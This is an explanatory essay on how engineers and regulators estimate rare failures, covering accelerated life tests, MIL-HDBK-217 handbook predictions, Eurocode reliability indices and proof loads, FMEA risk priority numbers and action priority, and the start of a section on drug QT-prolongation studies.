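Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. Escobar and Meeker describe an experiment to assess whether an electronic device would be reliable enough at 10°C over 10,000 and 30,000 hours. None of 30 units failed at 10°C, but 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. The analysts used the failures at the higher temperatures to estimate how the device's life depends on temperature, then extrapolated to 10°C.

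Small errors grow when engineers extend the relationship this far. Suppose the manufacturer estimates the activation energy by comparing chips at 125°C and 150°C. If the chips last 3.3 times as long at the lower temperature, the activation energy is about 0.7 eV, and if they last 2.4 times as long, it is about 0.5 eV. A modest error in that ratio could therefore change the acceleration factor for 55°C from 78 to 22.

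### What the conversion assumes

The failure mechanism in the test must be the one that operates in the field. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. A diode counted as failed when its light fell to 60% of its original level. None had failed when the test ended, so the analysts extrapolated each diode's decline to predict when it would fail. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mechanism had appeared. When the engineers first tried to use the results from that setting, they got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so the analysts had to leave those results out.

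A harsh test can also lead engineers to underestimate a mechanism that matters in ordinary use. Suppose a chip normally runs at 55°C and fails in two ways, one causing 10 failures per billion hours and the other 100. The first has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the second only 0.3 eV, so heating the chip to 125°C multiplies the first rate by 78 but the second by only 6.5. The heated chip would have about 1,420 failures per billion hours. An engineer who divided this by 78 would predict 18 in ordinary use instead of the true 110.

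The model must also have the right mathematical form. In a related analysis of diode data, analysts added a term that let the effect of temperature depend on the current. The new model fitted the test results better, but it predicted that diodes would fail sooner in ordinary use than under the harsher test conditions. That error was obvious, but a model that is wrong by a factor of five may look reasonable. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data typically provide no useful check on the model near normal conditions.

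Some faults don't get worse as stress increases. Porter's *Wrong Method* describes valves that failed at one temperature and performed well at any higher or lower one. A test at a higher temperature would have missed the fault, and no acceleration factor could have corrected the result.

Even with the right model, the activation energy may be uncertain. For an adhesive-bonded power component that would run at 50°C, experience suggested a value between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor for a test at 120°C was between 13 and 46. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who accepted factors of about 10 but called much larger ones "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". If the chip manufacturer claimed a factor of only 10, its upper bound would rise from 500 to about 3,900 failures per billion hours. Evans's limit is a rule of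 thumb, and Escobar and Meeker calculate a factor of 491 for one type of failure in electronic devices. But the result depends more on the model and less on the test as the factor grows.

Finally, the tested units must represent the ones customers will use. Thomas notes that the few units in a highly accelerated test often come from a pre-production lot. Later changes in materials or workmanship could introduce a weakness that those units didn't have. Product lifetimes also tend to vary more in the field than in a laboratory, because owners use the products in different ways and places.

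*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes two expensive failures that followed accelerated tests. In one, General Electric stopped testing a new refrigerator compressor after a year without a failure, and more than a million were in service by 1987. The first failure came after a year and a half. Virtually all of the compressors would eventually have failed too soon, though the first failure alone was weak evidence of this, since the first among a million units comes much earlier than a typical one. Replacing the compressors the company could find cost more than $450 million.

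The other product was a lead-acid battery that AT&T introduced in 1972, with a predicted life of 70 years based on an accelerated test. Problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of the hundreds of thousands it had installed. Meeker chose both cases as examples of reliability disasters, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. The outcomes alone also don't show which assumption was wrong.

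### Handbook predictions and field reliability

Testing every component of a complex product takes time, so many electronics companies have looked up failure rates in a handbook instead. The best known is the US military's MIL-HDBK-217. It gives a base failure rate for each type of part. The engineer multiplies this rate by factors for temperature, electrical stress, quality and environment, then adds up the results for all the parts. The temperature factor works like an acceleration factor, but the handbook combines failure mechanisms that respond differently to heat.

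Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), of the University of Maryland, argue in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* that the method is too flawed to repair and that the Defense Department should cancel it. The National Research Council published their paper as an appendix to its report on the reliability of defense systems, but the criticism is not the Council's own finding.

In one compilation of 14 products, from office computers to aircraft engine controls, the measured average time between failures ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the prediction from MIL-HDBK-217 or a similar method, and 12 of the 14 did better than predicted. In a US Army survey of defense systems, by contrast, predicted times between failures were 1.2 to 218 times as long as those demonstrated in testing or field use.

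The handbook's focus on parts may explain some of the optimism about defense systems. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused only 16% and 22% of failures in electronic systems. Design, manufacturing, software and other causes accounted for the rest. Predictions for individual products can also be too pessimistic, because engineers may have to use an old part's failure rate for a newer, better part. In one extreme case, someone extended the handbook's model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips and got an average time between failures of 13 seconds.

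Even supporters have conceded that the handbook is a poor guide to actual failure rates. Peter and colleagues quote one who wrote in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability". The handbook could still be useful for comparing designs, because predictions that are all wrong by the same factor would rank the designs correctly.

A 1987 test of military radios from nine vendors can be used to check this defense. Two of the radios had the same predicted time between failures, 2,000 hours, but one averaged 624 hours and the other 51. The most reliable radio averaged 6,903 hours, although three others had higher predictions. Peter and colleagues conclude that the predictions didn't rank the radios accurately. The rank correlation between predicted and observed times is positive, at about 0.54, but with only nine radios a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The Army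 survey, which covered many kinds of system, also found that handbook predictions could not be used to compare them.

These tests are demanding because the radios came from different companies and the Army's systems ranged from communications devices to missile launchers. The handbook's predictions for two versions of a circuit from the same factory would share more of their errors, so it might rank them better. But the handbook treats steady temperature as the main stress to reduce, while many electronic products are more sensitive to repeated heating and cooling. A designer could therefore lower the predicted failure rate with a change that barely reduces the actual one.

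The handbook remained popular partly because it is simple and familiar. Peter and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which 80% of respondents still used it, although an Army regulation later barred it from requests for bids. *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience* (Nicholls, 2007) presents an alternative, 217Plus, which uses Bayesian methods to update predictions with test and field data. Peter and colleagues object that 217Plus still relies on constant failure rates. They prefer to model the physics of each failure mechanism, but acknowledge that this has its own errors and requires knowing the conditions in which a device will be used.

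The National Research Council recommends that reliability engineers examine the models that link extreme stress to normal use before anyone relies on them. It also recommends combining contractors' tests, Defense Department tests and field results in a database that engineers could use to check those models.

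## Design loads, characteristic values and the reliability index in structures

The designer of a bridge usually has only one bridge and can't test it until it breaks, as an electronics company can with a hundred chips. Structural engineers therefore start from things they can measure many times, such as the strength of steel samples, the yearly peak wind and the weight of snow. A design code turns these measurements into a severe case that every structure must be able to withstand.

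The Eurocodes are the common European standards for designing buildings and bridges. The first of them, *EN 1990:2002* (British Standards Institution edition, 2002), contains the general rules. The engineer starts with a characteristic value for each load and strength, usually a stated percentile of its distribution, and then applies safety margins called partial factors, which raise the loads and lower the strengths. The structure passes if the resulting design strength is at least as large as the design load.

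### Percentiles and return periods

The characteristic strength of a material is normally its 5th percentile, the value that 5% of samples would fall below in an unlimited series of tests. If the strength of a type of beam follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, its characteristic strength is 50.1. For the structure's own weight, which varies little, engineers use the average.

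For climatic loads such as wind and snow, the characteristic value is the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, which corresponds to a return period of 50 years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one larger load in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A building designed to last 50 years will therefore probably carry more than its characteristic snow load at some point, and its safety depends on the partial factors.

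Few places have weather records long enough to read off a one-in-50-year load directly, so engineers fit a distribution to the yearly maximums. CEN's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft of the revised European standard, uses the Gumbel distribution, which allows for occasional very large values. The characteristic load is then the average yearly maximum plus 2.59 standard deviations. If the yearly maximum snow load on a roof averages 0.5 kilonewtons per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.2, the characteristic load is about 1.02.

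BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), an amended edition, recommends a partial factor of 1.35 for permanent loads and road traffic on bridges, and 1.5 for most other variable loads. The basic check for a roof that carries its own weight and snow is then:

Characteristic strength / material factor ≥ 1.35 × weight + 1.5 × characteristic snow load

The material factor differs between materials. If the roof weighs 1.0 kilonewton per square metre, the design load is 1.35 + 1.53 = 2.88 kilonewtons per square metre, 43% more than the sum of the two characteristic loads.

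The factor of 1.5 raises the snow load to 1.53, a much rarer load that occurs about once in 1,300 years under the fitted distribution. The return period of the design load depends on how much snow varies from year to year. With the same average, it would be about 6,400 years for a standard deviation of 0.1, but only about 580 years for a standard deviation of 0.4. American earthquake engineers had a similar problem when they used the same return period everywhere and got risks of collapse that differed from place to place.

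Two variable loads seldom peak together, so the standard allows engineers to reduce one of them. On a road bridge, for example, they usually count the wind alongside heavy traffic at no more than 60% of its characteristic value. Explosions and vehicle impacts often have no usable record of frequency, so the engineer specifies a design value for the individual project, much as a bank supervisor specifies a recession without giving it a probability.

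### The reliability index

Partial factors give a structure a margin without stating how likely it is to fail. To calculate that, engineers treat strength and load as random quantities and subtract the load from the strength. A negative result means failure. The reliability index is the average of this margin divided by its standard deviation:

Reliability index = (average strength − average load) / √(strength SD² + load SD²)

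Suppose that strength has a mean of 60, the largest load during the structure's life has a mean of 30, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 6. The mean margin is 30 and its standard deviation is √72, or 8.49, so the index is 3.54. A normal variable has a probability of about 0.0002 of falling more than 3.54 standard deviations below its mean, so about one such structure in 4,900 would fail.

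An index of 3.09 corresponds to a failure probability of one in 1,000, and an index of 4.75 to one in a million. These probabilities come from the far ends of the distributions, where measurements are scarce. If both standard deviations were 7 instead of 6, the index would fall to 3.03 and the failure probability would rise sixfold, to 0.0012. If the load instead kept its original mean and standard deviation but followed a Gumbel distribution, the failure probability would be about 0.002, ten times the original figure. BSI acknowledges that the Eurocode evaluations used normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", although extreme-value distributions such as the Gumbel would be more appropriate.

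### What a proof load adds

Engineers can test a finished structure by applying a proof load, which is deliberately high. If the structure holds, they know it can carry at least that much. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes proof loads, inspections and monitoring among the evidence for assessing existing structures.

Suppose the structure in the example has carried a load of 45 without damage. Its strength must then be above 45. Only 0.6% of such structures are weaker than that, but they account for about 60% of the expected failures. The new failure probability is:

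P(strength above 45 and load above strength) / P(strength above 45) = 0.000082 / 0.994 ≈ 0.00008

A heavier load rules out more of the weak structures, but it also breaks more of them.

| Proof load | Chance that the test breaks the structure | Failure probability if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 0.04% | 0.00017 |
| 45 | 0.6% | 0.00008 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 0.00002 |

A proof load of 45 would break about 30 times as many structures as would otherwise fail in use, and most of those would have lasted their full service lives. The test may still be worthwhile, because engineers can clear people from the structure and watch for early signs of damage.

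A structure might also survive the test with damage that nobody notices. In the example, a hidden loss of 1.7 in strength, less than 3% of the average, would return the failure probability to 0.0002, its value before the test. Even an undamaged structure may corrode later, or the wind may load a part that the test did not.

### Targets that differ from failure rates

The Eurocode targets depend on how serious a failure would be. The table lists BSI's minimum values for the reliability index and adds the corresponding probabilities.

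| Consequences of failure | Examples | Index, one year | Index, 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Low | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |

The one-year and 50-year figures are nearly the same requirement. An index of 4.7 means a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million each year, which gives an index of about 3.8 over 50 independent years. The years aren't fully independent, because a beam that is too weak one year stays too weak the next. The targets apply to single members such as beams and columns. A whole structure is normally more reliable than one member, according to the Joint Research Centre.

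The standard lets engineers convert a target index into design values. The design load is the average load plus 0.7 times the target index times the load's standard deviation, and the design strength is the average strength minus 0.8 times the target index times the strength's standard deviation. With a target of 3.8, the design load in the example is 30 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 6, or 46.0, and the design strength is 60 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 6, or 41.8. The structure fails the check because the design load exceeds the design strength. This agrees with its index of 3.54, which is below the target. Dividing the characteristic strength of 50.1 by the design strength gives a material factor of 1.2.

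Most of the factors in the Eurocodes, however, were adjusted mainly to match a long tradition of satisfactory building, rather than derived from such a calculation. BSI describes the calculated failure probabilities as "only notional values" that are used to calibrate codes and compare structures and do not necessarily represent actual failure rates. The calculation assumes that people design and build the structure correctly, but the actual failure rate depends significantly on human error.

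*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. If a calculation left out human error but predicted all other failures perfectly, the true failure rate would be 2.5 to 10 times the calculated one.

The exact share of failures caused by mistakes is uncertain. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators often stop once they have found a "design error" or a "construction error", without asking whether a tight budget or poor planning made the mistake likely. Almost any failure can be blamed on somebody's mistake if "mistake" is defined broadly enough. But a British inquiry, the Bragg Report, also found hardly any failures caused by a problem that the technology of the time couldn't have solved.

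A larger safety factor gives some protection against small mistakes, but Ren and colleagues quote the researcher Allen, who considered safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". If a builder leaves out half of the steel in a beam, a somewhat larger factor won't make up for it. The Eurocode system relies on supervision to catch such mistakes. It recommends that a separate organization check the design of structures with high consequences of failure. Colleagues of the designer may check ordinary structures, and the designer alone may check low-consequence ones.

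Even rare mistakes can cause most failures. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an error halves the average strength of one structure in 1,000, from 60 to 30. Each of these structures has an even chance of failing, which raises the overall failure probability by 0.0005, to 0.0007. Errors now cause about 70% of failures, but the standard calculation leaves them out and still gives 0.0002. A proof load of 45 would break more than 99% of the flawed structures and bring the failure probability down to about 0.00008. Proof loading is therefore more valuable than it appears when errors are left out of the calculation.

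In principle, engineers could compare the targets with counts of collapses. If the annual target of 1.3 in a million were a true failure rate, ten million structures, each with one critical member, would suffer about 13 failures a year. By the rule of three, about 2.3 million years of combined service without a failure would show that the rate was no higher than the target. The buildings in a large city could accumulate that much service in a decade or so. But the count would include failures from human error, and it would mix buildings from different periods, many of them stronger than the minimum. Investigators would have to separate the failures by cause before comparing those not due to human error with the calculation.

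*Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), describes its one-year targets as compatible with statistical observations. The targets come from a cost-benefit analysis of how much safety is worth paying for, so they can be of the same order as observed failure rates without predicting how often a particular kind of building will fail. CEN's draft warns that calculated failure probabilities "are not directly related to the observed failure rates" because of human error.

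### Whether a notional probability is still useful

A probability that leaves out the main cause of failure arguably should not be called a failure probability. An owner who reads "1 in 14,000 over 50 years" will naturally take it as the chance that the building's beams will fail. The standards contain much the same caveat, but only in notes and annexes that few owners will read.

The defence of calculated risk is that engineers use it to compare designs. *Reliability Requirements* describes it as a comparative measure that is a property of the analysis and its assumptions, and warns against treating it as a property of the physical structure. To calibrate a code, code writers choose a set of typical structures and trial partial factors, design each structure with those factors, and calculate its reliability index. They then adjust the factors until the indices are as close as possible to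 the target. This can keep a code from requiring much higher reliability of a steel beam than of a timber one, if the code writers use the same assumptions throughout.

As with the military's electronics handbook, such comparisons work only if the omitted failures affect the designs about equally. A complicated structure may have a calculated failure probability of 0.00001 and a simple one 0.00007. If mistakes, which the calculation leaves out, add 0.0008 to the complicated structure and 0.0005 to the simple one, the simple one is safer.

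The Joint Research Centre calculated reliability indices for structural members designed under the choices made by different European countries. They ranged from 2.9, for a composite steel and concrete slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom, and the Centre concluded that reliability was generally good. The two extremes correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 500 and 1 in 190 billion. Nobody could verify the second figure, and the wall's true chance of failure, including mistakes by bricklayers, is almost certainly much higher. The range also shows that designs under the same family of codes can have very different calculated margins. This is a problem for a system justified mainly by its consistency, although some of the difference may reflect deliberate national choices.

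### The second-generation Eurocodes

Europe is replacing the Eurocodes with a second generation. Both generations are available from 2023 to 2028, and the United Kingdom will withdraw the first on March 30, 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*. The CEN draft kept the target reliability indices of 3.8 over 50 years and 4.7 over one year for ordinary structures, and the calculation still leaves out human error. The draft expanded the consequence classes from three to five, although the Eurocodes' design rules fully cover only the middle three.

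The revision also includes a separate part for existing structures, as the Joint Research Centre's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) explains. An engineer assessing an old bridge can use evidence that doesn't exist for a new design, including the results of a proof load test.

BSI and *The Second-Generation Eurocodes*, from the German institute for building technology (DIBt), both name climate change as one of the revision's concerns. Malakatas (2025), in *The second generation Eurocodes*, lists two new parts on environmental loads, one for waves and currents on coastal structures and one for atmospheric icing. Engineers also have to decide whether past weather is still a fair guide to the loads they already design for.

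A characteristic load is set using a base rate from old records, and that rate changes when the climate does. In the snow example, if the average yearly maximum rose by 10% and the spread stayed the same, the 50-year load would occur about once in 36 years. If the average fell by 10%, as it might where winters become milder, the same load would occur about once in 69 years. A longer record wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate, because its oldest years would come from a different climate.

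## Multiplying severity by occurrence in failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team scores the severity and frequency of each possible failure and multiplies the scores. Many companies that make cars, appliances or medical equipment use it for new products, which often have no records to show how frequently each failure occurs. Structural engineers, by contrast, can use weather records to estimate how often heavy snow will load a roof. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates FMEA to 1949, when a US military standard first described it. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

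The team first lists what each part of the product does and how it could fail. For each failure, it writes down the effect, the cause, and any existing measures to prevent or detect the problem. It then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates the effect, from barely noticeable to a danger to life. Occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection rates how hard it is to catch the problem before the product reaches a customer, so 10 means the team expects to miss it. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

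Suppose that a team analyses an electric kettle.

| Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cut-out stays closed | Kettle boils dry and may start a fire | Contacts weld together | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Lid hinge cracks | Lid won't close and the owner returns the kettle | Brittle plastic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Water-level marks rub off | Owner has to guess the amount | Weak ink | 2 | 4 | 10 | 80 |

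The possible fire comes last, behind the faded marks.

### What the multiplication assumes

The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying scores, however, treats the ratios between them as meaningful. The statistician Donald Wheeler (2011) calls the result "nonsense squared" in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*. In the kettle example, multiplication treats a fire as twice as bad as a broken hinge, and a cracked hinge as five times as common as a welded cut-out.

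The order of the risks can change even if the ranks don't. Suppose each extra point on the severity and occurrence scales means a doubling. A fire is then 32 times as bad as a broken hinge, and a welded cut-out is one-sixteenth as common as a cracked hinge. Since the detection scores are equal, the fire is twice as large a risk as the hinge, but the risk priority number makes it two-fifths as large. Both readings rank the effects and the frequencies in the same order, so the ranks alone can't show which is right.

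Real scales have uneven steps. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied hospital teams whose occurrence scale gave 5 to a failure that happens every six months, 8 to a monthly one and 9 to one that happens every three to four days. Moving from 5 to 8 therefore means a sixfold increase in frequency, while moving from 8 to 9 means roughly a ninefold one. On this scale, a failure scored 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 5 for detection has a risk priority number of 225, and so does one scored 5, 9 and 5, although the second happens about 50 times as often. The two are equal risks only if the first does about 50 times as much harm each time.

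Shebl and colleagues also set out several objections by the engineer Bowles. The thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 distinct products, and as many as 24 combinations share the same one. No product is a multiple of 11 or lies between 900 and 1,000. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product for a failure scored 3, 8, 8 but only 24 for one scored 8, 3, 8. The gaps and ties would do little harm if the ratios between scores were right, since a coarse measure can still put risks in roughly the right order. But very different failures can tie. Wheeler found that a dangerous fault that appears without warning in about one car in three, and that engineers have a fair chance of catching at the design stage, gets 360. So does an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch.

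The objection doesn't apply when one failure scores higher than another on every scale, because that failure ranks higher however the team spaces the scores. *Criticality Assessment Methods*, a guide from the software company PTC, describes a ranking that compares severity and occurrence without multiplying them. Failures that no other failure outranks share first place, the next set shares second place, and so on. In the kettle example, the fire and the hinge tie for first and the faded marks come second. The team still has to decide between the fire and the hinge.

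### What the single number hides

The severity score is often a judgement about a bad outcome, while the occurrence score estimates a rate. Once the team has multiplied them, a reader can't tell which one made the product high. In Barsalou's example, a score of 120 could mean a threat to life that the company is very likely to detect (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2) or an almost unnoticeable problem that it will probably miss (2, 6, 10).

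The number also doesn't show how good the evidence is. An occurrence score of 5 may come from the warranty records of a million kettles or from a guess in a meeting. It may also be based on tests instead of use. A correction sheet for the car industry's handbook, the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), allows an occurrence score to be lowered on the basis of product validation, which the original wording allowed only for scores of 7 and above.

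Another problem arises when the two scores describe different events. Suppose the contacts weld together in one kettle in 10,000 and one in 20 of those kettles starts a fire, so fires occur in one kettle in 200,000. A team that combines the severity of a fire with the frequency of welded contacts overstates the frequency of fires by a factor of 20.

Something similar may have happened in the hospitals. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, but the corresponding incident reports recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams, who had to imagine each failure, sometimes assumed the worst effect, while the people who filed reports had seen what actually happened.

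### Whether teams agree

In an earlier study, Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two groups of staff from two hospitals in one English health service trust to separately analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012) summarizes the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each group identified about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One group's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The groups also disagreed on the five most important failures, which wouldn't have happened if one group had simply scored everything higher. Their two lists of recommendations had 65 entries in total, with only nine recommendations in common.

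Two teams are too few to show how often such teams disagree, and a hospital ward may be harder to analyse than a kettle. The later study compared the same teams' analyses with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed.

The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. This comparison is weaker evidence against the teams because many incidents may go unreported. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a hospital's reporting system captured only about 6% of the adverse events that a review of patients' records found. At that rate, an event that appears in the reports once a year happens about 17 times a year. But missed doses did appear in the reports, so underreporting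 can't explain their absence from the teams' lists.

Other teams have found more agreement when they used broad groups. An abstract in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014) describes a radiotherapy team that scored 81 steps in its work and divided them by risk priority number into high, intermediate and low risk. On review, the team recommended moving only ten steps to a different group. But the reviewers started from the score-based groups and might have agreed less if they had sorted the steps from scratch. Averages can also hide disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, which surveyed medical physicists and radiation therapists, individual risk priority numbers reached at least 300, but the highest average across both professions was 142.

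### The case for keeping the number

Defenders of the method say that engineers use the number only to order a worklist, and still apply their own judgement. A roughly right order may be good enough, particularly if the team eventually deals with everything on the list.

The defence fails when an organization ignores every failure that scores below a cut-off. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selected only failures that scored at least 100 for further evaluation, to keep the number manageable. The same cut-off would remove the fire from the kettle team's list but keep the hinge. Barsalou cites advice against using any cut-off but notes that some customers in industry insist on one.

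Many companies have therefore added a separate rule for severity. According to Quality Digest (2020), the car industry's earlier practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. This rule would cover the fire, but not a failure scored 8, 1, 5, which might cause serious damage but has a risk priority number of only 40. Companies that use the rule also accept much of the objection, because they no longer rely on multiplication to flag the most dangerous failures.

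The strongest defence of FMEA is that discussing possible failures is useful. Even Wheeler says that when a product is still being designed and no data exist, an FMEA can reveal something the designers have overlooked. Shebl and colleagues agree that mapping a process together is useful, but see no need to turn possible failures into scores. They warn that a team may start trying to lower its risk priority numbers instead of protecting patients.

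The discussion also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical hospital analysis, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half each. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a recent six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time.

### Risk matrices and action priority

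A risk matrix avoids multiplication by using a table that assigns a priority level to each combination of frequency and severity, but it can still misrank risks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes they rate the smaller risk higher.

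Even a two-by-two matrix can produce such a reversal. Suppose a probability above 50% counts as high, as does a loss above 500,000. A hazard has medium priority if one of the two is high, and low priority if neither is. A hazard with a 10% chance of losing 700,000 then has medium priority and an expected loss of 70,000, while one with a 40% chance of losing 400,000 has low priority and an expected loss of 160,000. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is common. The reversal is a mistake only if the company wants to rank hazards by expected loss. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 700,000 might rightly worry more about the first hazard.

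Cox recommends using risk matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements built into them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but argues that they encourage discussion, make priorities more consistent and direct attention to the highest risks. The argument for FMEA is much the same, and both arguments are weaker if managers treat the rating as a measurement.

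The car industry has since replaced the multiplication with a lookup table. In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, and VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint handbook (AIAG, 2019). Suppliers had previously had to follow different manuals for American and German customers. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with "action priority", according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the product or record why the present controls are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, neither is required. A revised standard from SAE International (2021) also introduced action priority, although Barsalou notes that it still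 allows the older number.

The table separates the two failures that both scored 120, giving the threat to life high priority and the near-unnoticeable problem low. But all three kettle failures get low priority, including the fire, because an occurrence score of 1 gives low priority at every severity. A failure scored 10, 1, 10 for severity, occurrence and detection is low, while one scored 3, 8, 5 is medium. Raising the fire's occurrence score from 1 to 2 would make its priority medium, and raising it to 4 would make it high.

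Much therefore depends on whether the team can justify a score of 1. By the rule of three, even finding no welded cut-outs in 3,000 kettles would rule out only a rate above about one in 1,000.

In Wheeler's alternative, the team writes its scores as a three-digit code, in the order severity, occurrence, detection, and sorts the codes from highest to lowest. Severity then takes strict priority, so the fire ranks first. A reader of his article pointed out the drawback that 811 outranks 799, even though the second failure is only slightly less severe and is far more common and harder to detect.

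To test whether action priority would save work, Barsalou generated 10,000 random sets of scores. About 3,200 had high priority, while about 5,100 had a risk priority number of at least 100. Acting only on high priorities would therefore shorten the list by 38%, but including medium ones would make it about as long as the list based on risk priority numbers. The two methods also disagreed on some sets. About 8% of the high-priority sets had a risk priority number below 100, and 13% of the low-priority sets had one of at least 100.

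A simulation like this mostly counts the cells of the table. Of the thousand possible combinations of scores, 322 have high action priority, 210 medium and 468 low, and 513 have a product of at least 100. Real scores aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so a company might save more or less work than the simulation suggests. The simulation also can't show whether the failures that action priority selects are the ones that later cause harm.

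*Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making* (Komatina et al., 2025) presents a new ranking method for the car industry that combines action priority, the risk priority number and other criteria. To support the approach, Komatina et al. report that an earlier version gave results closer to conventional FMEA than the other methods in the comparison did. This resemblance is weak evidence that the new ranking is right if the conventional ranking is partly arbitrary.

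### Calculating criticality from failure rates

When failure rates are available, engineers can replace the scores with quantities that they can legitimately multiply. PTC's *Criticality Analysis* distinguishes this quantitative approach from risk priority numbers and other qualitative methods. The usual formula is:

Criticality = part's failure rate × share of its failures that take this form × chance that this form has the stated effect × hours of use

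Suppose the kettle's cut-out fails once per million hours of use, 20% of its failures are welded contacts, 5% of those start a fire, and a kettle runs for 500 hours in its life. The criticality is 0.000001 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 500 = 0.000005, or five fires per million kettles. The calculation doesn't include severity, so engineers add up the results only for failures of similar severity. Otherwise, a large number of broken hinges could outweigh a fire.

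Each term can have its own evidence, so a reader can see which one is weak. The failure rate might come from field records or a handbook, either of which can contain errors. The 5% chance of fire might be a guess, and if the true figure were 50%, there would be 50 fires per million kettles. The manufacturer could check it by deliberately welding the contacts of some kettles and letting them boil dry. If 60 kettles boiled dry in independent trials without a fire, the 95% upper bound on the chance of fire would be about 5%.

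## High-dose heart-rhythm studies and drug safety reports after approval

To test whether a drug might cause a potentially fatal heart rhythm, a company gives volunteers a high dose and looks for a smaller, reversible change that may precede that rhythm. It can't induce the rhythm itself to see how many volunteers die, the way a kettle maker can weld a cut-out's contacts together to see how often a fire follows.

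That change is a longer QT interval. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the QT interval runs from the start of the large spike in each heartbeat to the end of the wave that follows it. During this time the heart's lower chambers fire and then reset electrically for the next beat. The interval gets shorter as the heart speeds up, so researchers correct for heart rate, usually with Fridericia's formula:

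Corrected QT interval = measured QT interval / (seconds between beats)^(1/3)

For example, at 80 beats a minute, a measured interval of 363 milliseconds is corrected to about 400, a typical value for a healthy adult.

Some drugs slow the heart's electrical resetting and lengthen the QT interval. This can set off torsades de pointes, an abnormal fast rhythm in which the ECG trace twists around its baseline. Torsades can turn into ventricular fibrillation and cause sudden death. It is rare with most drugs. Wiśniowska, Tylutki and colleagues (2016), in *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*, put the risk for drugs that don't treat the heart at from under 0.01% to 0.1%.

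Trials before approval are too small to count such a rare event. If a drug causes torsades in one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. By the rule of three, seeing none would rule out only a risk above one in 1,000. Early trials also leave out many of the people most at risk. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, published its advice in *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). The ICH suggests excluding people who have heart failure or low potassium, or who take other drugs that lengthen the QT interval, until the company knows how the new drug affects it.

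### The thorough QT study

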